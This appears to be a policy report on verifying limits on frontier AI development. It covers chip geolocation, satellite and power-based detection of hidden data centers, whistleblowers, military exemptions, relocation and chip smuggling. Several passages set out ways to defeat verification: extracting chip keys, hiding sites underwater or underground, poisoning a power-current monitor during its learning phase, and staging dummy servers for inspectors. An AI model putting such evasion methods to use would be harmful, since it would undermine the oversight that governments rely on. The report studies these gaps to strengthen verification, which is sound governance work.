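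Inspectors could eventually check a chip's location remotely. A server would send the chip a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers. A cheat could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer. But someone who extracted the key could answer from a different machine. Scher and Thiergart therefore think chips will need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on this method. Until then, inspectors can visit data centers and count the chips.

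### Finding the building

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a large data center needs cooling equipment that analysts can see from above. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how this equipment becomes less distinctive as sites get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which few other buildings of its size, about 2,000 square meters, have. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits into a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units. An automatic classifier they cite found every data center above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones.

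These results are for sites that nobody had tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. Even at known sites, estimates from images are rough. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI counts cooling fans to estimate a site's power. The true cooling capacity can be half or twice the estimate.

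Power records are of limited help in finding a secret data center. A data center draws roughly the same power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The suspect state may also control the utility that keeps the records, or avoid the grid. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of what the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce.

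A state could put its chips under the sea, where the water would hide and cool them. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that repairs would be the main obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Technicians fix many such faults by reseating a connector or cleaning a cable, which they could not do inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. Construction would also be hard to hide, since perhaps only 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues think a state violating a treaty would more likely choose an underground site or a disguised one on land.

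### Cheating inside a known data center

A state could also run forbidden training in a data center it has declared. Inspectors could prevent this today by switching off the chips and checking that they stay off, but then nobody could use them. If the chips stay on, inspectors need a way to distinguish training from permitted work.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a promising way to detect undeclared work without access to the chip's software. A sensor around the power cable recorded the current while the chip was idle or answering requests. A program learned the patterns of current during this permitted work and then flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

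Inspectors could not yet use the method on a large scale because, at that rate per chip, a 10,000-chip data center would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Kimpson also found a way to defeat the monitor. If the operator secretly runs training while the monitor is learning what permitted work looks like, it may treat training as normal and never raise an alarm.

Other tools are further from use. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters inside the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. An agreement that began sooner would have to rely on resident inspectors or switching off many of the chips.

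### People who might talk

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three use devices in or beside the chips, and a cheating state could probably get around these until engineers solve several open problems. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. They need no new technology, but their effectiveness is hard to judge because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

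Suppose 1,000 people know about a hypothetical program, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them exposes it that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 100 people, the chance is under 10%, so a state has good reason to keep the staff small.

Rewards could make each person more likely to speak up. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An offer of asylum for the whole family might matter more to someone in a police state. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined government could stop its staff from contacting anyone, so they suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person.

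Inspectors can only interview people they know about, but the absence of well-known researchers is a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

### What the missing chips could do

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large training runs often achieve around 40% of the chips' top speed. If 10,000 hidden chips ran for a year, they would perform:

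10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is roughly twice Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. The table repeats the calculation for larger numbers of chips, assuming each chip draws 1.3 kilowatts.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Compared with GPT-5 | Time to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 2 times | 3 days | 13 megawatts |
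| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 19 times | 7 hours | 130 megawatts |
| 500,000 | 6.3 × 10²⁷ | 95 times | 83 minutes | 650 megawatts |

Developers rarely disclose how much compute they used to train their newest models, so estimates for late 2026 have to be extrapolated from earlier ones. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs would now take about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, starting from GPT-5, or 5 × 10²⁷, starting from Grok 4. A covert program would need between 4 and 40 years to match that with 10,000 chips, or about one to ten months with 500,000.

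These figures probably overstate what one program could do. The MIRI researcher's guess covers all unmonitored chips, which would probably belong to many owners in several countries. A program also needs chips for experiments and for running its finished models. If it hid its chips at many small sites, it would lose some of their output. But it could avoid most of the work by starting from an open-weight or stolen model.

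Better algorithms could matter more than any of this. After three more years of improvement at the historical rate, 10,000 chips could achieve in one year what would take 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, which is within the range for the largest training runs of late 2026. A regime that counted chips perfectly but allowed research to continue would therefore only delay a small covert program.

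### Why research is harder to restrict

Researchers can develop many new methods with very few chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that half could have been developed with eight or fewer H100 chips. Eight H100s fit in a single server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

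Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a covert program would eventually have to test its methods on a larger scale. MIRI proposes that inspectors reviewing the code of declared training runs compare it with a list of known methods. An unknown method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. This check would stop a covert program from running its tests in declared data centers, but not on hidden chips.

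Laws against frontier AI research would probably discourage most researchers from doing it. Scher, a researcher at MIRI, guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. He also guesses that if the 500 most important people stopped, algorithms would improve at perhaps a third of the present rate. Governments could watch 500 people fairly closely.

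This advantage is disappearing, because AI now does part of the research at frontier companies. A state with a capable enough model could run thousands of copies on hidden chips, and it would need few human experts who might defect or attract attention. Inspectors could still monitor what AI models do in declared data centers, and people would object less to that than to surveillance of human researchers. But inspectors would have to cover almost every cluster, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Lifland (2026) similarly argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that developers can use unmonitored compute to evade the limits in nearly every proposal to slow AI research.

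Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on research. Governments could quickly set up channels for whistleblowers, hold interviews and require employees to sign statements that no forbidden work is under way. AI software that reviews a company's code for forbidden research is promising, but inspectors would need to know that the company had submitted all its code and that the software was reliable.

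### What earlier secret programs suggest

States have hidden very large weapons programs for many years. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then expanded its work on them, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments got a detailed account only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the program's institutes, defected to Britain. Russia admitted to the program in 1992. If each employee had a 0.1% chance per year of exposing the program, dozens would have done so every year, so the 1,000-person example may greatly overestimate the chance of exposure in closed societies.

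Iraq hid its attempts to enrich uranium for most of the 1980s, although international inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site. The inspectors checked the material Iraq had declared, while some of the secret work went on in other buildings nearby. They uncovered the program in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to give them much wider access. Iraq concealed its biological weapons until 1995. Inspectors built much of the case against it by counting imports of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, which far exceeded what its hospitals needed. Chip accounting would work in much the same way, by comparing a state's chip imports with its known needs.

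Libya decided in 1995 to pursue uranium enrichment and bought equipment from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. American and British intelligence had penetrated the network, and in October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy. Libya, which was already negotiating with the United States and Britain, gave up the program that December. The program was vulnerable because it relied on foreign suppliers, and a covert AI program without domestic chips would be vulnerable for the same reason.

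These cases can't show how often concealment succeeds, because nobody can count the programs that remain secret. But intelligence services seem to underestimate programs more often than they overestimate them. According to Good Authority, a political science website, since the 1960s they have underestimated countries' nuclear progress ten times as often as they have overestimated it. Their assessments were also less accurate for larger and more complex programs.

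Inspectors have improved their methods since Iraq. Newer agreements also require states to declare certain non-nuclear buildings and open them to inspection, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). The treaty banning chemical weapons goes further and allows short-notice inspections anywhere in a member state, but no member has requested one.

Nuclear and biological weapons programs differ from AI development in several ways. Nuclear work can leave radioactive particles that inspectors can collect years later, whereas AI training leaves only heat and electricity bills. Secret AI work could also be much faster: Iraq had no bomb after about a decade, but 10,000 hidden chips could match GPT-5's training run in about six months. Inspectors who needed years to find them would be too late. However, advanced chips are far harder to make than bacteria, and their supply chain is easier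 to watch.

Governments may also have less reason to accept inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that some nuclear agreements depended on each side accepting that it was vulnerable to the other. A state that expects a lasting advantage from being first in AI may not accept such vulnerability. Inspections can also expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections. An AI agreement might similarly cover large data centers but leave out small clusters and research, where a covert program would be most likely to operate.

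### A supervised project for comparison

If governments halted frontier AI development, they would gradually lose track of what a covert program could achieve. One proposal is for international authorities to run a closely supervised "shadow" project with as many chips as they think a covert program might have. They could use its progress to judge how dangerous the hidden chips had become and whether to tighten the limits.

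The project might itself build the dangerous system that the halt is meant to prevent. If international supervision could make such work safe, the world would probably not need a halt. The MIRI researcher, who is undecided about the idea, compares it at its worst to chasing a ghost off a cliff, and at other times to hiring friendly hackers to test a company's security. The hacker comparison holds only if the project stops well short of a critical attempt, and its supervisors may not know at what point an attempt becomes critical.

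The results would depend heavily on how many chips the authorities chose to use. A project with 10,000 chips would be reassuring only if no covert program had many more, while one with 500,000 would be among the largest AI efforts in the world. The project would also add a real risk in order to measure one that might not exist. The case for it would be stronger if inspectors found evidence of an actual covert program, because the authorities could then match its size instead of guessing.

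## What do military and national-security exemptions leave outside?

A government that wants to train frontier AI outside a consolidation regime may not have to hide it, because most AI laws exclude military work at least in part. So far this gap seems small. There is no public evidence that any armed force has trained its own frontier model, and the best-known military programs adapt models that companies built. A binding limit on civilian training would make the exemptions much more valuable, since military work could then be the only lawful way to keep training frontier models.

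### What each law excludes

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit exclusion. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively" for military, defense or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* justifies the exclusion partly on the ground that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

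Article 2(3) exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A company that offers one system to both armies and businesses must still follow the Act, and a military system comes under it once the police or a civilian agency uses it. But the Act would hardly affect an army's own frontier model even without this exemption, because it regulates products and does not apply to research and development before a model reaches the market or enters service.

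The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization of 46 states, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes national defense from the treaty. Members may also exempt activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption." The European Commission (2025) explains that the treaty also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. This last exclusion may be the largest for frontier AI, because it also covers most civilian training runs.

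The United States has no federal law that limits frontier training, so the Pentagon needs no exemption. The White House's April 2025 rules on how federal agencies use AI exclude national security systems. Bills in Congress mostly concern how the military uses AI. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, the AI Guardrails Act would forbid the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons and would restrict the use of AI in domestic surveillance and lethal force. The HALO Act, as Gizmodo describes it, would give a human commander the final say over autonomous weapons. Neither bill would limit the size of the models the Pentagon can train.

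California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows that the law excludes risks from lawful federal activity. Legislators added this exemption by amendment, according to a California Assembly analysis. It is narrower than the European exclusions, because a company with a Pentagon contract still has to publish its plans for other risks, though it may redact details to protect national security.

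The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would come much closer to a consolidation regime. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on systems that took 10²⁵ or more operations to train. The pause would last until a new Department of AI had set rules, and companies would then need a federal charter. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, even internally.

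*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary from Senator Sanders's office, lists no exemption for defense work and applies the ban to any "person or entity." That wording would clearly cover contractors but might not cover the Pentagon. US courts generally presume that "person" in a statute does not mean the government, so the Pentagon's status would depend largely on how they read "entity." The armed forces would also have strong reasons to seek an exemption. One of the listed traits is the ability to break into computers, which military cyber units want.

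China's main rules for chatbots and similar tools, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply only to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. They leave out organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so a model for the People's Liberation Army would fall outside them. Other Chinese laws leave the security of military networks and data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Any limits on military AI would probably come from the commission and might never become public.

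### Civilian models, military models and projects that change hands

Frontier models are dual-use, meaning that the same model can serve civilians and soldiers. The table shows how the rules would treat three cases.

| Rule | Commercial model that an army also uses | Model that an army trains only for itself | Civilian project that moves under military control |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covers the commercial product | Does not apply | Does not apply until civilian use resumes |
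| Council of Europe convention | Covers civilian use | Does not apply | Does not apply to defense work |
| SB 53 | Covers the company, except for risks from lawful federal activity | Does not apply | Covers the company only while it remains the developer |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Covers the company | Unclear | Covers contractors; unclear for the Pentagon |
| China's Interim Measures | Cover the public service | Do not apply | Do not apply without a public service |

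If an army uses a model that a company has already trained for the public, the total risk already includes the risk from training it. The army adds a critical attempt only if its changes to the model, or the way it deploys the model, create a danger that the civilian version lacks. For example, a military version might have more authority to act by itself, on a secret network that outside researchers can't examine. An army that trains a frontier model from scratch adds a whole attempt.

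A project that moves from military to civilian use is the hardest case for lawmakers. If a company trained a model under a defense contract and later prepared a civilian version, the EU's rules would apply when that version reached the market. That is early enough for most products, which do harm only once people use them, but too late for a critical attempt, which could go wrong during training or the first internal use.

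Governments can't always escape EU law by invoking national security. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that existing case law and other legislation may limit the Act's exclusion, and that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security. ECNL, a group that defends civil society, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots worry that authorities could still use intrusive AI whenever they cite national security. Both arguments are mainly about surveillance and policing, and a court case about a frontier training run would probably take longer than the run itself.

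If the United States consolidated its frontier AI development into a single project run by the Pentagon, a law with a broad defense exemption would no longer apply to any of that development.

### What armed forces do with frontier models

In July 2025 the Pentagon hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it develop AI tools for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Each contract was worth up to $200 million, which would have bought fewer than 6,500 H100s at the 2025 price, so the Pentagon was paying for access and expertise rather than a frontier training run.

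The Pentagon has since asked for changes to the companies' models. Lawsuit documents show that it wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates," according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). Fewer refusals make misuse easier, but they don't by themselves make a system harder to shut down. On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to a portal that already offered Google's Gemini. About 3 million military and civilian workers have access, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Tucker notes in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) that the OpenAI product is for unclassified work.

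The best evidence of the Pentagon's dependence on companies is its dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic wanted assurances that its models would not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for all lawful purposes. In early 2026 the Pentagon ended Anthropic's contract and named the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued over the designation (BGR, *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified work to other systems, and also reports early use of "military-tuned" frontier models. A military with a comparable model of its own would have had an obvious replacement.

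Chinese practice looks similar. In 2024, researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool they had built from one of Meta's open-weight Llama models. In 2025, the PLA repeatedly sought tools based on DeepSeek's models in its procurement notices. France's armed forces have an agreement with Mistral. Journalists reported in 2025 that Israel's Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, had gone further and developed a language model from intercepted Arabic conversations. That model was a specialist tool, and nothing suggests that it was near the frontier.

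Armed forces could keep a larger project secret, so the lack of public evidence isn't conclusive. Some governments also have the hardware. El Capitan, a US supercomputer for nuclear weapons research, has 44,544 chips, each about as fast as an H100 on paper. If they ran at 40% of their top speed, they could perform as many operations as GPT-5's training took in about six weeks:

6.6 × 10²⁵ / (44,544 × 0.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 3.8 million seconds, or 44 days

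The machine is committed to other work, and its owners would still need data and a team able to run such a project. Recruiting that team is probably the greater obstacle, because the leading companies employ many of the best people and pay them far more than a government can. Ordering a whole company under military control would remove that obstacle.

Interest in more advanced systems is growing. Congress has set up a committee of senior defense officials to consider future AI, according to Lawfare. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have the Pentagon prepare for artificial general intelligence. The Pentagon could prepare for such systems without building them, but officials who expect a rival to have one may want their own.

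### How nuclear inspectors handle naval reactors

Nuclear safeguards have had a comparable gap for half a century. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most of its members from making nuclear weapons but not from using nuclear fuel to power submarines. The standard inspection agreement, from the early 1970s, therefore lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that the treaty permits.

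A state that withdraws nuclear material from inspection for use in a submarine must promise not to use it in weapons. It must also tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) how much it is withdrawing and of what kind. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA must agree to the arrangements, but it can't demand secret details about the submarine.

No state used this clause in its first fifty years. Canada planned to buy nuclear submarines in 1987 and dropped the idea two years later. In 2018 Iran told the IAEA that it intended to build naval reactors, which worried other governments because such reactors can run on uranium close to weapons grade. Brazil, which is building a nuclear submarine, began discussing special procedures with the IAEA in 2022.

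Under the AUKUS agreement of 2021, the United States and Britain will help Australia acquire submarines fueled with weapons-grade uranium. A reactor of this type probably contains several hundred kilograms of this uranium, and the IAEA counts 25 kilograms as enough for a bomb. To reassure other countries, the partners plan to deliver the reactors as sealed units that never need refueling. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and it could not use the fuel in a weapon without further chemical processing. China still objects that the deal sets a dangerous precedent.

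An AI regime could copy parts of this system. An army might declare how many chips it was withdrawing from civilian inspection, where they were and when they would return, without revealing what software they ran. A promise about how the chips would be used would be much harder to verify. Inspectors can measure uranium when it comes back, but a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has translated documents. The closest equivalent of a sealed reactor would be hardware that could run existing models but not train new ones, and engineers would first have to make such hardware reliable.

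The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a stricter model. It applies to armed forces but lets members make small amounts of the most dangerous agents for purposes such as testing gas masks. Each member may hold no more than a tonne of these agents in total, and inspectors visit the facilities that make them. An AI treaty could similarly allow a declared military cluster with a fixed limit on training compute.

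### Should armed forces be exempt?

Supporters of exemptions can argue that national defense requires both secrecy and AI. Inspectors who examined a military model might learn which weapons it helped design or which weaknesses it had, and a rival could exploit both. Even politicians who want limits on military AI accept that the military needs it. *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a summary by Senator Slotkin's office of the bill described above, urges the Pentagon to develop and field AI "at speed and at scale."

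Exemptions also make agreement easier. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes the Council of Europe's exclusions as concessions usually needed to satisfy many nations. Without them, the treaty might have had far fewer signatories. A treaty that covers only civilian developers could still bind nearly every frontier developer known today.

Defense needs are a much stronger argument for using and adapting existing models than for training new ones. ChatBIT's creators adapted a model with 13 billion weights using about 100,000 military dialogues. If each dialogue had 1,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 1/13,000 of the MIRI draft's limit on further training. Armies could therefore do a lot of useful work with existing models without any exemption, even under the MIRI draft, which is one of the strictest proposals.

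An exemption for frontier training would have much worse consequences. It would protect projects that few outsiders could check, and it would be hard to limit to one country. If the Pentagon could train above the limit, Beijing would demand the same right for the PLA, and each would have to assume that the other was using it. Under a US-Chinese halt meant to prevent all critical attempts, two exempt projects, each with a 5% risk of disaster as in the earlier example, would raise the total risk from zero to almost 10%.

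Someone also has to decide what an exemption covers. Another amendment filed with the House Rules Committee in June 2026 would deny the Pentagon money to develop or use advanced AI that poses an unacceptable risk to human control, but the Secretary of Defense would decide which systems pose that risk. In the naval case, a state at least has to reach an agreement with an outside agency before it withdraws material from inspection.

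## Does restricting development at home push it abroad or underground?

If a government restricted frontier AI, work at a private developer without a military exemption could continue in three ways. The company could move abroad, its researchers could take jobs in other countries, or some of them could carry on illegally at home. All three are forms of displacement, meaning that the rules cause work they would have covered to take place beyond their reach. This excludes work by researchers who would have emigrated anyway.

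Displacement can be expressed as a rate:

displacement rate = extra work outside the rules / work that stopped inside them

At 0%, the restricted work ended, and at 100%, all of it moved. In the earlier example, merging six of ten developers reduced the total risk from 40% to 20%. If one of the six teams re-formed abroad and made its own attempt with a 5% risk, the total would rise to 24%. If the move made that team more careless, raising its risk to 15%, the total would be 32%.

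What a developer can bring along depends on the route.

| | Company relocates | Researchers emigrate | Work continues secretly at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Needs export licenses or new chips abroad | None | Hidden stock; smugglers must supply the rest |
| Capital | May keep foreign investors | New employer's money | Only money it can hide |
| Customers | Some, if their governments allow it | None | Almost none |
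| Colleagues | Those willing and able to move | A few at most | Those willing to risk prison |
| Know-how | Weights, code and data | What they remember | Weights, code and data |

### Companies that relocate

The Chinese start-up Manus, which makes an AI agent that runs on other companies' models, moved its headquarters to Singapore within a few months in 2025. It wanted access to Western investors rather than an escape from limits on development. The founders set up a holding company in the Cayman Islands. They transferred 40 core engineers and laid off the other 80 employees, according to UTS (2026).

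Meta then bought Manus for more than $2 billion. In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the companies to undo the deal (Gordon 2026, *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal shows how far*). Semafor reported that China also barred two of the founders from leaving the country. By August, Manus was preparing to operate independently again, still from Singapore (Entrepreneur Asia Pacific, *Singapore-Based Manus Is Independent Again*). The Chinese government could undo the sale because Meta and the founders had interests in China, but it did not get the company to move back to China.

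Moving abroad would be much harder for a frontier developer, because export controls could keep it from buying or renting enough chips in its new country.

But regulators may struggle to tell who is using a data center. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 are. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation of Chinese-owned companies in the United States that leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. A relocated developer could use similar intermediaries, at least until suppliers cut those intermediaries off.

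### Researchers who leave

Researchers can move more easily than data centers, but most of those in the best study stayed where they were. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 researchers who had taken their first degrees in China, were at American institutions in 2019, and had written papers for a leading AI conference that year. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

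The few who left included some very influential people. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3. The number of departures is therefore a poor measure of their effect. If the 500 most important frontier researchers left at the same rate, 65 would go over six years. That is about twice the size of DeepSeek's core group, the 31 people who worked on all seven of its main papers, although more than 300 others contributed to at least one.

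That count comes from Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart's June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution. Most of the DeepSeek authors who had spent at least five years in the United States went back to China. This does not necessarily contradict Sheehan and Zhuang, because the study started with people who had written papers for a Chinese company and so was bound to find many who had returned. More usefully, it found that 145 of the 271 authors with known careers had never worked or studied outside China, so keeping researchers in the United States would not have stopped them from working for DeepSeek.

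The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI, although more still arrive than leave (Fortune, 2026). All these figures come from a period when frontier research was legal and very well paid there. If it became illegal, people who wanted to continue would have a much stronger reason to leave, but nobody has measured how many would.

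MIRI worries that even a few emigrating researchers could give a disproportionate boost to a program outside its proposed agreement. That seems plausible for a country that already has chips and engineers. A country without them would gain less, because the researchers can bring their knowledge of how to train a model but not the machines to do it.

### Smuggled chips

Anyone who continued in secret, or moved to a country under export controls, would need smugglers to get chips. The evidence on chip smuggling comes almost entirely from China, where smuggling has become a large business. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's AI compute.

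Epoch made this estimate in two ways. It first added up the chips in known cases, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for exaggerated allegations and undetected smuggling. With a central assumption that investigators had detected about a quarter of the total, this method gave 530,000. Epoch then multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave 700,000. The two results are fairly close, but both methods involve a lot of guesswork.

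Smuggling also seems to have grown quickly. Epoch estimates that about 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2025, three times its figure for 2024. CNAS (2025) estimated around 140,000 chips for 2024, close to Epoch's count of 169,000.

Two alleged schemes, one involving Megaspeed's missing chips and the other servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro, account for about nine-tenths of the volume in Epoch's list of known cases. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people, including Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. Another defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*,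 2026).

The indictment says Sun helped set up dummy servers for a US inspector in December 2025, after the real ones had gone to China. Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the alleged smugglers had used a hair dryer to remove serial-number labels and then stuck them on the fakes. Inspectors who visit data centers to count chips would therefore need to check that the chips work.

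Financial penalties look small compared with the value of the illegal trade. Over the 12 months to May 2026, the US Commerce Department announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures for illegal exports of chip technology to China, according to Fortune (2026). One case involving chipmaking equipment accounted for $252 million of this. The rest is less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case, though smugglers also risk prison.

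These figures suggest that a regime would struggle to limit a rival state's compute. They are weaker evidence about secret developers at home, because the smugglers were supplying China, where selling the controlled chips is legal and dealers could advertise them online. If China joined an agreement, its police could look for those dealers. But smugglers have probably already moved more than 500,000 chips, the upper end of MIRI's guess for how many would escape monitoring.

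### Could a drug cartel build frontier AI?

One reader of MIRI's proposal asked how it would stop a Latin American drug cartel from developing AI. Cartels are rich, interested in unusual technology and very hard to defeat. The reader expected a ban to leave many chips without a legal use and thought a surprising number of AI researchers would be willing to defect. If everyone else stopped, a cartel might see a chance to gain a decisive advantage over governments.

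A member of MIRI's team called this a non-trivial problem but disputed the point about chips. The draft agreement lets owners keep using chips for existing models under supervision, so most chips would still have legal buyers. Governments would also crack down on smuggling, and few people have the necessary skills. Some of them might defect, but they would face pressure from colleagues as well as the law.

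Money would probably not be the obstacle for the largest cartels, which are thought to earn billions of dollars a year, several times the price of 10,000 H100s. Cartels can also force people to work for them. Mexican journalists have reported that the Zetas kidnapped engineers to help maintain the cartel's private radio network.

However, a radio network is much easier to run than a frontier training program. The cartel would have to keep thousands of chips running for months in an area that soldiers might raid. It would also have to judge whether its researchers were making progress. If it lost a data center, it could not replace it as easily as a shipment of cocaine.

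The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a better-documented example of a private group attempting something this difficult. It had plenty of money, recruited trained scientists and ran secret weapons laboratories for several years. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax in Tokyo, but the strain was harmless. Two years later it released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway and killed at least 13 people. A non-state group can therefore hide a dangerous program for years, but money and qualified staff don't guarantee success.

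Criminals would more likely start from an open-weight model, which no government can withdraw. Anyone can keep a copy of Kimi K3 on a single large hard drive. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each and would fill the memory of 18 H100s. A group with that many chips could start with a model that was about five months behind the frontier when it was released.

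With open models, researchers who emigrate or go underground don't have to repeat years of expensive training. They lose only the advantage that the model they left behind had over the best public one.

### What happened after other bans

China's ban on cryptocurrency mining is the closest case with good data. Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that compete for newly created coins, and anyone can estimate the network's total computing speed, or hashrate. China had about three-quarters of the global hashrate in September 2019. After the government banned mining in June 2021, the global hashrate fell by 38%, which was roughly China's share just before the ban, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs 2021).

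| Share of global Bitcoin mining | Before the ban | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | About 38% | 0% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | 1.6% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

The 2026 figures come from Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) and the earlier ones from the University of Cambridge, so the two sets are not strictly comparable.

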